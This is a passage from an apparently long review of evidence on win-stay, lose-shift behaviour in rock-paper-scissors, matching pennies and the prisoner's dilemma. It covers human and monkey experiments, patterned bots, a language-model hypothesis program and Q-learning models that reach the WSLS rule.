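The baseline figure of 35.9 per cent should also be compared with how often these participants repeated moves in general. It is barely above the one third that random choice would produce, but they did not repeat moves very often after any result. Across the three scoring systems, they stayed after 29.3 per cent of ties. If they stayed after losses and ties about as often at baseline as they did across all three systems, their average stay rate at baseline was about 29 per cent. On that assumption, a win raised the rate by about 7 points and a loss lowered it by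 about 7, so the two halves of the rule were about equally strong relative to people's own habits.

### Averages and individuals

Forder and Dyson's participants stayed after 42 per cent of wins across the three scoring systems. If one player in five stayed after 80 per cent of wins and everyone else chose at random, the average would be 43 per cent. An average like this could come from a few people who follow the rule closely, many who follow it slightly, or a mixture that includes people who do the opposite.

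The first experiment by Zhang and colleagues suggests that people use a mixture of strategies. They recruited people online to play in pairs and did not tell them the payoffs in advance. Of the 90 players, 36 made moves that depended significantly on the last result. The researchers grouped these 36 by how often they stayed, upgraded and downgraded after each type of result.

Players who usually stayed after winning often shifted after losing, as WSLS prescribes, while players who usually shifted after winning often stayed after losing. The first group also showed a weak trend toward downgrading after losses, and the second toward upgrading after wins. After ties, most players mixed staying, upgrading and downgrading.

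Of the other 54 players, some stayed more than average whatever the result, some stayed less, and many had no clear preference. Some may also have followed WSLS or its reverse, but too weakly for the test to detect.

The popular claim that people play win-stay, lose-shift is therefore reasonable as a description of group averages in several experiments, but not as a prediction about a particular person. The evidence clearly supports it for only a minority of individuals, and some people do the opposite. A player who has just lost to a stranger therefore cannot rely on the stranger repeating the winning move.

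Two-person games may also produce weaker patterns than group games. Zhou expected this because each player in a pair sees the other's entire history and has a good reason to be unpredictable. Few of Zhang and colleagues' players seem to have exploited their partners. Over the 100 rounds, the two players' win counts differed by 7.5 on average, compared with about 6.5 for two people choosing at random.

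### A million online games

Laboratory players face one or a few opponents and usually have to remember earlier rounds themselves. In 2007, hundreds of thousands of people played Roshambull, a Facebook version of rock-paper-scissors that showed them their opponent's record. Before each best-of-three match, players could see how often their opponent had chosen each move, along with every throw from the opponent's last five matches. Batzilis, Jaffe and colleagues (2019) analyzed more than a million of these matches in *Behavior in Strategic Settings*.

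Among 7,758 experienced rock-paper-scissors players, each with at least 100 matches, 82 per cent chose the three moves about equally often on the first throw. But 47 per cent reacted significantly to the opponent's history shown on the screen, for example by playing more rock against opponents who had often opened with scissors. When the share of scissors in an opponent's earlier first throws was 17.6 percentage points higher, a typical amount of variation, newer players were 4.2 points more likely to play rock, and experienced players were 9.4 points more likely.

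Batzilis and colleagues also estimated how often experienced players used different levels of reasoning. About 74 per cent of the players' first throws fit someone who ignores the opponent's history, and 18.5 per cent fit someone who plays the best reply to the opponent's usual opening. The rest fit someone who expects the opponent to reason that way and plays the best reply to the throw that reasoning produces.

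The researchers analyzed only the first throw of each match, because later throws may also depend on what has just happened in the match. Their results therefore do not test WSLS, but they do show that when people can see a long record of the opponent's play, many use it, which a player following a strict memory-one rule would not do. The laboratory results may partly reflect how little information those players had.

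Reacting to history also made players predictable. An opponent who knew how people responded to the display, and remembered their own past moves, could have won 42 per cent of throws and lost 27 per cent. Experienced players won only 1.5 percentage points more often than they lost. The app did not show players their own history, so they would have had to remember it to know what their opponents were reacting to.

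### Estimates in the prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection is the most informative outcome for detecting WSLS, because WSLS then cooperates, while tit-for-tat, grim and unconditional defection all defect again. It is also the only outcome after which WSLS and grim differ.

The highest estimate comes from Wedekind and Milinski (1996), in *Human cooperation in the simultaneous and the alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*. They classed 70 per cent of their 58 participants as Pavlov-like, meaning similar to WSLS, and 30 per cent as similar to generous tit-for-tat, which forgives some defections. The shares were the same whether the players moved at the same time or took turns. The participants were first-year biology students in Bern who played for money and, according to the textbook *Frozen Evolution*, did not know the theory of the game.

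Dal Bó and Fréchette found almost no WSLS in their 2011 experiment. Their participants played many short games against changing partners. The payoffs were T = 50, P = 25 and S = 12. The reward R for mutual cooperation was 32, 40 or 48, and the probability of another round was ½ or ¾, which made six versions of the game. Using the method described in the previous section, they estimated the shares of six strategies in each version. The estimate for WSLS was zero in five versions and 1.9 per cent in the other.

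The estimated shares of the other strategies varied widely with the payoffs and the expected length of the game. In the version least favorable to cooperation, an estimated 92 per cent of people defected unconditionally and 8 per cent used tit-for-tat. In the most favorable version, the estimates were 0 and 56 per cent.

Payoffs that make WSLS a bad strategy do not fully explain its low estimates. WSLS is an equilibrium against itself if the probability of another round is at least (T − R)/(R − P). This threshold is above 1 when R is 32, so the condition cannot be met, but it is two thirds when R is 40 and about 0.09 when R is 48. The condition held in three of the six versions, and the estimates of WSLS in those three were 0, 0 and 1.9 per cent.

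People also rarely chose WSLS when they had to design a strategy. In *Strategy choice in the infinitely repeated prisoners' dilemma*, Dal Bó and Fréchette asked participants to design strategies that would then play in their place, and the common choices included tit-for-tat and grim. Designing a strategy made almost no difference to how people played, so these choices are probably a fair guide to their ordinary behavior.

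### Why the estimates differ

Part of the gap comes from sorting players into only two categories. Wedekind and Milinski's two shares add up to 100 per cent, so every student counted as similar to either generous tit-for-tat or WSLS. Generous tit-for-tat cooperates after exploiting a cooperator, while WSLS, grim and unconditional defection all keep defecting. A player using grim or unconditional defection may therefore look more like WSLS than like generous tit-for-tat.

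The Pavlov-like students also did better than strict WSLS players would have, losing less to defectors. *Frozen Evolution* notes that players drew on several earlier rounds. A player who learns to stop returning to cooperation with a defector no longer makes the response that separates WSLS from grim. "Pavlov-like" is therefore a much broader category than WSLS in Dal Bó and Fréchette's estimates, where departures from the rule are allowed only as random errors.

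Strategy estimates also depend on how experienced the players are and how long the games last. Dal Bó and Fréchette estimated strategies only from games that began after a participant had played 110 rounds, by which time many people had settled into a way of playing. Their games lasted two or four rounds on average, depending on the version. A player who cooperates first and meets a defector reaches mutual defection in round 2 at the earliest, so a response to it can appear only in round 3 or later. When the probability of another round is ½, only a quarter of games get that far.

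Researchers can also reach very different conclusions from the same data if they consider different lists of strategies. Drew Fudenberg, David Rand and Anna Dreber reanalyzed one version of the 2011 experiment and estimated that 55 per cent of participants used tit-for-tat. Yves Breitmoser, using data from the same version, estimated that 90 per cent used a strategy called semi-grim. A semi-grim player usually cooperates after mutual cooperation, usually defects after mutual defection, and cooperates with the same intermediate probability after either of the other two outcomes.

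These two estimates differ on what people do after only one player has defected. But tit-for-tat and semi-grim, unlike WSLS, both favor defection after mutual defection. The evidence against widespread WSLS in these games therefore depends less on which candidate strategies are considered than the estimated share of tit-for-tat does. Anwar and Georgalos also estimate a low share of WSLS, 4.8 per cent, among people who could not chat with their partner.

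### Longer games

*Inferring strategies from observations in long iterated Prisoner's dilemma experiments* (Montero-Porras, Grujić and colleagues, 2022) used the longest games in this group of studies. Participants in Brussels played 100 rounds without knowing how many there would be. In one version, 92 people kept the same partner throughout, and in the other, 96 changed partners every round. The payoffs were 4, 3, 1 and 0, which suit WSLS better than the standard payoffs.

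The researchers first grouped people by how often they had experienced each of the four outcomes, rather than starting from a list of strategies. They then divided each group by how often its members cooperated after each outcome, and fitted a hidden Markov model to each subgroup. In such a model, a player moves through unobserved states, each with its own probabilities for each action, so the model can represent someone who changes strategy during the game.

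People with fixed partners fell into three groups of about 30. One group mostly experienced mutual cooperation, one mostly mutual defection, and the third a mixture. Among the cooperators, Montero-Porras and colleagues describe one subgroup's play as similar to tit-for-tat and another's as similar to WSLS. The second subgroup sometimes forgave a partner's defection and sometimes returned to cooperation after mutual defection.

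Neither the tit-for-tat-like players nor the WSLS-like players fit their label closely. A strict WSLS player would never forgive a one-sided defection in the next round. Over the whole game, the tit-for-tat-like players were more likely than the WSLS-like players to cooperate after mutual defection, even though WSLS prescribes cooperation in that case and tit-for-tat prescribes defection. Montero-Porras and colleagues do not estimate what share of players used WSLS, and they conclude that people showed such conditional behavior but did not use it consistently.

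People who changed partners every round defected more than those with fixed partners, and it took 11 subgroups rather than eight to describe their behavior. When asked whether the other player's previous move had influenced their decisions, 52 per cent of them said yes, compared with 80 per cent of people with fixed partners.

The two cooperative subgroups differed mainly in the first 25 rounds, when people were still trying different moves. Montero-Porras and colleagues therefore warn that experiments with fewer than 25 rounds mostly record people learning the game. But more rounds do not necessarily make the rule easier to identify, because both subgroups settled into steady mutual cooperation after round 25.

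## What do opponents with known rules reveal about a player?

Every rule earns the same on average against a random opponent, so a player has no reason to drop a habit. Sundvall and Dyson point out that any way of playing could count as rational in that situation. Such games show what people do when their choices don't affect their average earnings, but not whether they could play differently.

If a researcher instead programs the opponent to follow a pattern, there is one correct response after each result. Players who learn to make that response, even against their habits, have adapted. Comparing two groups that face different patterns helps, because a fixed habit would look the same in both.

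### Two bots with opposite rules

Zhang and colleagues used two such programs, or bots, in their second experiment. The WSLU bot usually follows win-stay, lose-upgrade, and the WDLS bot usually follows win-downgrade, lose-stay. The table gives the probability of each step.

| Bot | Bot's last result | Stay | Upgrade | Downgrade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **WSLU** | Win | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| | Loss | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
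| | Tie | ⅓ | ⅓ | ⅓ |
| **WDLS** | Win | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| | Loss | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| | Tie | ⅓ | ⅓ | ⅓ |

Suppose a player has just won with rock against a bot's scissors. After that loss, the WSLU bot will probably upgrade to rock, so the player should upgrade to paper. The WDLS bot would probably repeat scissors, so the player should stay with rock.

If the player instead loses with rock against paper, the WSLU bot will probably repeat paper, so the player should downgrade to scissors. The WDLS bot will probably downgrade to rock, so the player should upgrade to paper.

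| Player's last result | Correct response to WSLU bot | Correct response to WDLS bot |
|---|---|---|
| Win | Upgrade | Stay |
| Loss | Downgrade | Upgrade |
| Tie | Any | Any |

The WSLU bot usually plays the move that won the last round, so the correct response is the move that neither side played. The WDLS bot usually plays the move that lost, so the correct response is the move that won.

### What each way of playing earns

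A score against one of these bots means little unless we know what other ways of playing would score. We can calculate those scores by treating the game as a Markov chain, a process in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. Here, the state is the player's last result (win, tie or loss).

A player who always responds correctly wins the next round with probability 0.8 after a win or a loss, and ties or loses with probability 0.1 each. After a tie, all three results are equally likely. Let W, T and L be the long-run shares of wins, ties and losses. Ties then satisfy

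T = 0.1(W + L) + T/3.

Since W + L = 1 − T, this gives T = 3/23, or about 13 per cent. L satisfies the same equation, so it is also 3/23, which leaves W = 17/23, or about 74 per cent. Net wins (wins minus losses) are 14/23 per round, or about 61 per 100 rounds. The calculation is the same for both bots.

A player who always makes the best reply to the opponent's last move does much worse. After a win against the WSLU bot, this player stays and usually ties, because the bot switches to the same move. After a loss, the player downgrades and usually wins. In the long run, the player wins 35 per cent of rounds, ties 45 per cent and loses 20 per cent, or about 14 net wins per 100 rounds. Against the WDLS bot, the same player usually wins again after a win and loses again after a loss. The winning and losing streaks cancel out, so the player breaks even.

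The next table gives long-run net wins per 100 rounds for these and other fixed rules. The win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS) player shifts in a random direction after a loss.

| Way of playing | Against WSLU bot | Against WDLS bot |
|---|---|---|
| Correct response | +61 | +61 |
| Best reply to the last move | +14 | 0 |
| Always stay | −39 | +39 |
| Always upgrade | +39 | 0 |
| Always downgrade | 0 | −39 |
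| WSLS, random direction | +8 | +47 |
| Random | 0 | 0 |

A fixed rule can therefore look like skill against one bot and failure against the other. Someone who plays rock every round, knowing nothing about the opponent, would beat the WDLS bot by 39 rounds in 100 and lose to the WSLU bot by the same margin.

### How people scored

Zhang and colleagues had 196 people play 100 rounds against one of the bots. They told the players their opponent was a computer algorithm but not how it behaved. Another 129 people had failed an attention check, so the results describe fairly attentive players.

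The 99 people who faced the WSLU bot averaged 4.72 net wins, and the 97 who faced the WDLS bot averaged 19.10. Both averages are significantly above zero, but only 8 and 31 per cent of what correct play would earn.

Players could have scored 4.72 against the WSLU bot without learning. A player who stayed after 42 per cent of wins and 21.5 per cent of losses, as Forder and Dyson's participants did, and shifted equally often in each direction would average about 4 net wins against the WSLU bot and 3 against the WDLS bot. Such mild habits could not account for the 19.10 against the WDLS bot.

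Players who faced the WDLS bot adapted to it. They stayed after wins far more often than they shifted, and the other group did not show so strong a tendency. An existing habit of staying after wins could also produce the higher score, since strict WSLS earns 47 net wins against the WDLS bot, but Zhang and colleagues assigned people to the bots at random, so a habit that strong should have appeared in both groups.

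It is less clear what the players had learned. They also stayed more after ties, when it made no difference, and had no significant preference after losses, when they should have upgraded. This looks more like a general tendency to repeat moves, which happened to work against the bot, than knowledge of the bot's rule. Repeating one move every time would have earned them twice as much.

Zhang and colleagues' article is inconsistent about what people did after losing to the WSLU bot. According to the results section, they preferred to stay, but according to the abstract and discussion, they preferred to shift. The results section probably has the comparison backwards, because the scores fit a preference for shifting better. Staying after a loss to this bot usually means losing again, and the researchers report no clear preference after wins that could have made up for those losses. If players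 had no preferred direction after wins, a score of 4.72 implies that they downgraded after losses about 22 percentage points more often than they stayed.

If so, people shifted after losing to the WSLU bot, as they should have, but not reliably in the right direction. Zhang and colleagues conclude that people notice an opponent's repeated moves more easily than the direction of its shifts. The correct responses may also differ in how naturally they come to mind, since it is easier to think of playing the move that just won than the move nobody chose.

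### Which patterns people miss

The largest experiment of this kind is in Brockbank and Vul's *Repeated rock, paper, scissors play reveals limits in adaptive sequential behavior* (2024). The experiment supplied the human games that Wang and colleagues compared with those of language models. In it, 411 people each played 300 rounds against one of 15 bots, scoring 3 points for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss.

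Seven of the bots in *Understanding Human Limits in Pattern Recognition* followed a fixed rule 90 per cent of the time and made each of the other two moves 5 per cent of the time. A player who knew the rule could therefore win 90 per cent of rounds. The paper reports how often people won.

| Bot's rule | People's average win rate |
|---|---|
| Four bots: upgrade own last move; downgrade own last move; beat the player's last move; copy the player's last move | 58 to 67% |
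| Stay after a win, upgrade after a loss, downgrade after a tie | 41% |
| Upgrade after a win, downgrade after a loss, stay after a tie | 40% |
| A different step for each combination of last result and previous step | 34% |

People quickly learned to exploit the four bots whose next move depended on a single earlier move. They made little progress when the bot's next move depended on the last result, and none when it also depended on the bot's previous step. Many people's own play depends on results, but the players were poor at spotting the same kind of pattern in an opponent.

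The bot in the second row of the table follows the same rule as the WSLU bot after wins and losses. Brockbank and Vul found that people did better than chance against it only in the last 100 of the 300 rounds. Zhang and colleagues' players had only 100 rounds and faced a noisier version, which may be another reason they did poorly.

Even in the last 100 rounds, people won significantly more than a third of the time only after ties. They had apparently learned one part of the rule but not the other two. The improvement came late, which fits learning better than a fixed habit of rarely downgrading after ties. Such a habit could produce some success against both result-based bots, since the correct step after a tie was to stay against one and upgrade against the other, but it should have helped from the start.

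### Bots that exploit the player's patterns

The other eight bots each kept counts of how the player had moved, predicted the player's next move from one kind of pattern, and chose the move that beat it. Players could avoid losing only by not showing the pattern their bot tracked.

People beat the bots that tracked the simplest patterns but lost to those that tracked the most complex ones. In the first group, one bot counted how often the player's next move beat, copied or lost to the bot's last move, and 22 of the 26 people who faced it finished ahead. In the second group, one bot predicted the player's next step from the combination of the last result and the player's previous step, and it finished ahead of 22 of its 26 opponents.

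Another bot predicted the player's next step from the last result alone. It would have beaten a strict win-stay, lose-upgrade player almost every round, and even mild habits should have put people behind on points over 300 rounds. Yet the 22 people who faced this bot broke even on average. The tendencies people show against random opponents therefore seem to weaken, or become less regular, when an opponent exploits them.

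A player can sometimes beat an adaptive bot without understanding how it works. Brockbank and Vul simulated players who took the same step every round, such as always upgrading, against the bot that tracked replies to its own last move. About 36 per cent of these players gained 0.2 net wins per round, most of the rest broke even, and about 10 per cent lost every round. The outcome depended on how the game began. Human players who faced this bot stepped more regularly than those who faced the bot that would have exploited such regularity. Brockbank and Vul infer that people used a regular step when it worked and dropped it when it did not. The simulations make that plausible, but the analysis was exploratory.

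### Why people miss them

People could fail to exploit a pattern because they never think of it, because they think of it but cannot confirm it, or because they know it and still choose the wrong reply. *Understanding Human Limits in Pattern Recognition* tries to separate these explanations using Hypothetical Minds, a program built around a language model.

The program logs every round. The language model reads the log and writes a guess at the opponent's rule in ordinary words, such as "opponent counters my previous move". It then predicts the opponent's next move under each of its five best guesses. After the round, each guess's score moves 30 per cent of the way toward 1 if the prediction was right, or toward −1 if it was wrong. Once a guess scores above 0.7, which corresponds to being right about 85 per cent of the time, the program stops looking for new ones and plays to beat the move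 predicted under that guess.

With GPT-4o as the language model, the program won 74 to 77 per cent of rounds against most of the bots with simple rules. Like people, it did only slightly better than chance against the result-based bots and no better than chance against the most complex one. When the researchers gave it a correct description of the opponent's rule, it won more than 80 per cent of rounds against six of the seven bots. Generating more guesses of the same kind did not help, but prompting it to consider new kinds of rule did. The program's main difficulty was therefore generating the right rule.

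Whether people have the same difficulty is much less certain. The program's win rates differed from people's by a root-mean-square average of about 20 percentage points per bot. It also did worse than chance against the bot that copied the player's last move, which people beat easily. The program could beat that bot when Llama 3 was its language model, so this failure came from GPT-4o rather than the program's design.

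More importantly, the program has a complete record of the game, while people had to remember each round's result. A person might therefore think of the right rule but be unable to check it from memory. Giving people the same descriptions would test this directly. If they then won as often as the program, their difficulty would also lie in thinking of the rule.

An account without verbal guesses also fits the same games. Wang and colleagues' best simple program for predicting people's moves learns how well each move has done after each combination of both players' last moves. It also counts how often the opponent has played each move, but doesn't track which moves tend to follow which. Both programs learn from past rounds, so we can't choose between them just by seeing that their win rates broadly resemble people's.

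### Learning to act against a habit

Sundvall and Dyson tested whether people find it harder to learn a response that conflicts with WSLS. In each of two experiments, 40 people played blocks of 90 rounds, some against a random computer and some against one with a pattern. In the first experiment, the patterned computer downgraded in 70 per cent of rounds and chose at random in the rest. A third of the random choices were also downgrades, so it downgraded in about 80 per cent of rounds overall.

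The correct response was therefore to copy the computer's last move. People did this most often after wins and least often after losses, even though copying agreed with WSLS only after losses. Sundvall and Dyson had expected people to have trouble after wins and ties, because copying meant leaving a winning move after a win and repeating a move that had not won after a tie.

They won 49 per cent of rounds and lost 24 per cent. This is better evidence of learning than a good score against the WDLS bot, because no player could get this result by repeating one move. Any player who takes the same step every round wins only a third of the time against this computer in the long run.

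In the second experiment, the computer usually upgraded, so to beat it people had to upgrade after wins and stay after losses, the reverse of win-stay, lose-shift. They still won about 47 per cent of rounds.

Against the random computer, the groups showed no tendency toward WSLS, unlike Forder and Dyson's participants. In the first experiment's low-stakes block, 13 people favored a particular shift after wins and only six favored staying. One possible reason is that people alternated between the two kinds of opponent, and shifting after a win had just worked against the patterned one. Each person's classification is also uncertain because it rests on about 30 rounds.

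### Losing on purpose

A player can change what counts as a win by trying to lose. In *Deliberately making miskates*, Zhang, Huynh and Dyson (2023) tested this with matching pennies, a game in which both players choose heads or tails and one of them wins if the choices match. Some participants tried to win as often as possible and others tried to lose. The computer opponent mixed random stretches with runs of the same choice in some blocks, and with runs that alternated between heads and tails in others.

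If the computer repeats its choice, a player who wants to win should stay after wins and shift after losses. If it alternates, the player should do the reverse. A player who wants to lose should do the opposite in each case. The table shows how often people in the first two experiments made the correct response. A player choosing at random would be correct 50 per cent of the time.

| Goal | Computer's pattern | Correct after reaching the goal | Correct after missing it |
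|---|---|---|---|
| Win | Repeats | 80% (stay) | 56% (shift) |
| Win | Alternates | 63% (shift) | 62% (stay) |
| Lose | Repeats | 77% (stay) | 55% (shift) |
| Lose | Alternates | 61% (shift) | 57% (stay) |

The players who were trying to lose treated a loss much as the others treated a win. Whether a loss disrupts play therefore depends on whether the player wanted it.

Zhang, Huynh and Dyson also conclude that WSLS has no special status, since people could follow the opposite rule just as consistently. They measured consistency by how strongly each response correlated with a person's win rate, and found shifting after wins at least as consistent as staying. But the correlation does not show how often people made each response. People stayed after 80 per cent of wins when staying was correct, but shifted after only 63 per cent when shifting was correct. Staying after a success may still come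 more easily, or a computer that repeats itself may simply be easier to predict than one that alternates.

### Monkeys against a computer that learns

People in these experiments played a few hundred rounds at most. In *Reinforcement learning and decision making in monkeys during a competitive game*, Lee, Conroy and colleagues (2004) had monkeys play matching pennies for much longer. A monkey chose one of two targets by looking at it and got a drop of juice if the computer had chosen the same one. *Strategic Information Processing from Behavioural Data in Iterated Games* reports that each monkey played tens of thousands of rounds against each of the two computer strategies that looked for patterns.

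The computer first chose at random, then looked for patterns in the monkey's past choices and exploited any it found, and finally looked for patterns in the choices and rewards together. Soltani, Lee and Wang (2006), in *Neural mechanism for stochastic behaviour during a competitive game*, report how often each monkey's choices agreed with WSLS. By chance, they would agree half the time.

| Monkey | Random computer | Computer tracking choices | Computer tracking choices and rewards |
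|---|---|---|---|
| C | 66.7% | 64.6% | 54.8% |
| E | 50.8% | 73.1% | 53.5% |
| F | 57.2% | 63.3% | 56.5% |

The computer that tracked only the monkeys' choices could not detect WSLS. A monkey that follows the rule in this game always chooses the target that the computer chose last. If the computer's choices are random, the monkey's choices repeat them one round later and look just as random, so the pattern appears only when we also consider the rewards. All three monkeys used WSLS more and more during this stage, although it earned them no extra juice.

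When the computer began to track rewards as well, following the rule reduced the monkeys' rewards, and all three moved back toward 50 per cent but stayed 3 to 7 percentage points above it. That difference is highly significant over so many rounds, but would be almost impossible to detect in one person's 100 rounds.

A pattern in play against a random opponent may be a new habit learned during the game, rather than an old one, even though there was nothing useful to learn. Each of the monkeys came to prefer one target during the random stage, and monkey E chose the right-hand one 90 per cent of the time. Soltani and colleagues explain this with a learning model in which choosing a target tends to raise its value, because the choice is rewarded half the time, and the higher value makes the monkey choose it again. If the monkey forgets slowly enough, a small chance imbalance grows into a lasting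 preference.

In a later experiment, monkeys gained and lost tokens against a computer that exploited their reactions to reward and punishment. According to the Yale Daily News, they gradually earned more by departing from those reactions and countering the computer's strategy. Just becoming less predictable would protect a player from exploitation but not produce a gain.

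## When do reinforcement learners arrive at win-stay, lose-shift?

A reinforcement learner that makes successful moves more likely behaves like a gradual version of win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS). A learner that stores separate values for its moves after each outcome can also learn WSLS in the prisoner's dilemma. Whether it does depends on the payoffs, how much weight it gives to later rounds, how often it tries moves at random, and its partner.

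### Learning by aspiration

In 2002, Michael Macy and Andreas Flache modeled players who compare each payoff with a target, or aspiration level. A player becomes more likely to repeat a move whose payoff was above the target and less likely to repeat one whose payoff was below it. The player uses only its own moves and payoffs. In *Reinforcement Learning Dynamics in Social Dilemmas* (2008), Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Gotts replicated the model and analyzed it further.

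The size of each adjustment depends on a stimulus, s. This is the payoff minus the target, divided by the largest gap between any payoff and the target, so it always lies between −1 and 1. Let p be the probability of the move the player has just made, and let l be a learning rate between 0 and 1. The new probability of that move is

**p + l × s × (1 − p)** if the payoff was above the target, and

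**p + l × s × p** if it was below.

Izquierdo and colleagues' main example has payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, a target of 2 and a learning rate of 0.5. The table shows what happens to a player who starts equally likely to cooperate or defect.

| Outcome (own move first) | Payoff | Stimulus | New probability of cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 3 | +0.5 | 62.5% |
| CD | 0 | −1 | 25% |
| DC | 4 | +1 | 25% |
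| DD | 1 | −0.5 | 62.5% |

Cooperation becomes more likely after CC and DD and less likely after CD and DC. These are the same directions as in WSLS.

If l × s were always 1 or −1, the player would always repeat a move after a good payoff and always change it after a bad one. With a target between the payoffs for mutual defection (P) and mutual cooperation (R), this rule is WSLS. In Macy and Flache's model, however, T and S produce a full stimulus in this game, but R and P produce only half of one. Even at a learning rate of 1, a player who was certain to defect would therefore still defect half the time after mutual defection.

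With smaller steps, two such players can take a long time to reach cooperation. In the example, the expected changes cancel out when both cooperate 37 per cent of the time, so their probabilities tend to stay near that level. But a lucky run can move them away from it. Five rounds of mutual cooperation in a row would raise both probabilities from 37 to 85 per cent, and further mutual cooperation becomes more likely as they approach 100 per cent.

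If both players are certain to cooperate and one defects by accident, each player's probability of cooperating falls to 50 per cent at a learning rate of 0.5. Two WSLS players would return to cooperation after one round of mutual defection, but these learners might not for some time. Izquierdo and colleagues found that even rare mistakes can greatly change the model's behavior.

Flache and Macy (2002) showed that the Roth-Erev payoff-matching model also predicts that players can reach cooperation through a lucky run, so seeing two players get there this way would not show which model they follow. Aspiration learning can also look like reciprocity. *Reinforcement learning account of network reciprocity* reports that aspiration learning accounts for conditional cooperation, in which people cooperate more if others have just cooperated. A player can behave this way without tracking others' moves,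 because its own payoff depends on what they did.

### Targets that move

A player's target may also change with experience. Suppose it starts at 2 and moves halfway toward each new payoff, in a game with the standard payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. If the player exploits a cooperator and gets 5, the target rises to 3.5, and mutual cooperation, which yields 3, now counts as a failure. A long run of mutual defection lowers the target toward 1, so a payoff of 1 gives the player less and less reason to change.

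Posch and colleagues analyzed when adjustable payoff targets lead players to an efficient outcome, and concluded that in many kinds of interaction a rule based only on a player's own payoff is not enough. Posch's *Win Stay, Lose Shift or Imitation* instead considers a large population whose members play single rounds against random opponents, each taking its current opponent's last payoff as its target. The population then earns the highest payoff that all its members can get at once.

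### Q-learning with a memory of one round

Aspiration learners adjust one overall probability of cooperating, so they cannot learn to cooperate after one outcome and defect after another, except through the temporary effect of the last payoff. Izquierdo and colleagues note that many people learn to cooperate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, although most earlier reinforcement models predicted that they would not. In 2001, Ido Erev and Alvin Roth traced the models' wrong prediction to the assumption that players can learn only single moves, not strategies such as tit-for-tat.

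Q-learning, a standard method of reinforcement learning, allows for conditional responses. With a memory of one round, a Q-learner has the same kind of four-row table as Kasberger and colleagues' programs. Each of its eight entries is an estimate of the total future reward from making one of the two moves after one of the four outcomes. After every round, the learner updates the entry it has just used:

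**new value = old value + α × (reward + δ × best value in the next row − old value).**

As before, α is the learning rate and δ is the weight on the next round. The "next row" is the row for the outcome that has just occurred. The learner usually makes the move with the higher value, but in a small fraction of rounds (the exploration rate) it picks a move at random.

The following table is an invented starting point for a game with the payoffs (T = 3.8, R = 3.6, P = 2 and S = 1.8) and settings (α = 0.1 and δ = 0.6) from *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2023).

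| Last round (own move first) | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting | Learner's move |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 8 | 8.5 | Defect |
| CD | 5 | 6 | Defect |
| DC | 5 | 6 | Defect |
| DD | 6 | 7 | Defect |

Suppose that both players defected in the last round and both now defect again. The learner gets 2, and the next row is again DD, where the best value is 7. The value of defecting after DD becomes

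7 + 0.1 × (2 + 0.6 × 7 − 7) = 6.92.

The other seven entries stay the same. Defecting still has the higher value in every row, so the learner's rule is unconditional defection.

### Which rules can last

Two Q-learners that keep adjusting to each other can settle only on rules that neither has a reason to change. Usui and Ueda (2021), in *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma*, checked all 16 deterministic memory-one rules, assuming that both players use the same one. Only three can last: unconditional defection at any δ, WSLS if δ is above (T − R)/(R − P), and grim (1, 0, 0, 0) if δ is above (T − R)/(T − P).

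WSLS can last only under the condition that makes it an equilibrium, so with the standard payoffs it can never last if δ is below 1. Grim can last with those payoffs if δ is above one half. Tit-for-tat does not last because a player facing it does better to stop retaliating.

Usui and Ueda also worked out what a learner should do against a partner whose rule never changes. The next table applies their formulas to two sets of payoffs at δ = 0.9.

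| Partner's fixed rule | Best rule with T, R, P, S = 6, 4, 1, 0 | Best rule with 5, 3, 1, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | Unconditional cooperation | Unconditional cooperation |
| WSLS | WSLS | Unconditional defection |
| Grim | Grim | Grim |
| Unconditional defection | Unconditional defection | Unconditional defection |

A learned rule therefore depends on the partner and the payoffs as well as the learning method. In the first game, the same program could learn any of four rules, and it would learn WSLS only if its partner played WSLS.

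Usui and Ueda tested part of this in simulations with payoffs of 6, 4, 1 and 0, a learning rate of 0.2 and an exploration rate of 1 per cent. Every value started at 0. Against a WSLS partner, the learner acquired WSLS at δ = 0.9 and unconditional defection at δ = 0.2, as the theory predicts. At δ = 0.9, cooperating after mutual cooperation was worth only slightly more than defecting (40 versus 39.3).

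In one simulation, against a grim partner at δ = 0.2, the learner should have settled on unconditional defection, but its learned values corresponded to grim. A strict grim partner never cooperates again after a defection, so the learner had only one chance to find out what it earns by defecting against a cooperator. That single update raised its estimate of the move's value from 0 to about 1.2, well below the true value of 6.25. When Usui and Ueda had the partner make a mistake in 1 per cent of rounds, the learner had more chances to try the move and learned to defect.

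Reading a rule from a table shows what the program will do, but some of its entries may rest on almost no experience.

### From constant defection to WSLS

Usui and Ueda's analysis shows which rules can last but not which one a pair of learners will reach. Bertrand and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, Q-learners can move from constant defection to WSLS, which they call Pavlov. They studied self-play, in which the two players are copies that share one Q-table.

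The invented table above meets their conditions, so we can use it to follow the process. We assume that the last round was mutual defection and that nobody explores.

1. Both players defect for 17 rounds. Each round lowers the value of defecting after DD, which is heading toward 2/(1 − 0.6) = 5. After 17 updates it falls just below 6, the value of cooperating.
2. Both players cooperate in round 18. The table still favors defection after CC, so they defect in round 19, cooperate in round 20 and defect in round 21. The two defections lower the value of defecting after CC from 8.5 to 7.99, just below the value of cooperating.
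3. Both players cooperate in round 22 and in every later round.

The table now favors cooperation after CC and DD and defection after CD and DC, which is WSLS. In between, the players followed (0, 0, 0, 1), cooperating only after mutual defection. Bertrand and colleagues call this rule lose-shift, although players following it also switch moves after mutual cooperation.

The starting values must be optimistic, but only within limits. If the value of cooperating after DD started below 5, the players would defect forever, because the value of defecting would never fall that far. If the value of cooperating after CC started below 6.5, they would alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Bertrand and colleagues confirmed in simulations that the players do not reach WSLS if any condition fails.

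Half of the final rule was also present before training. Two copies that never explore always make the same move, so CD and DC never occur and their entries never change. If those entries had initially favored cooperation, the same 22 rounds would have produced unconditional cooperation instead of WSLS. The training records would be identical, and only a one-sided defection would distinguish the two rules.

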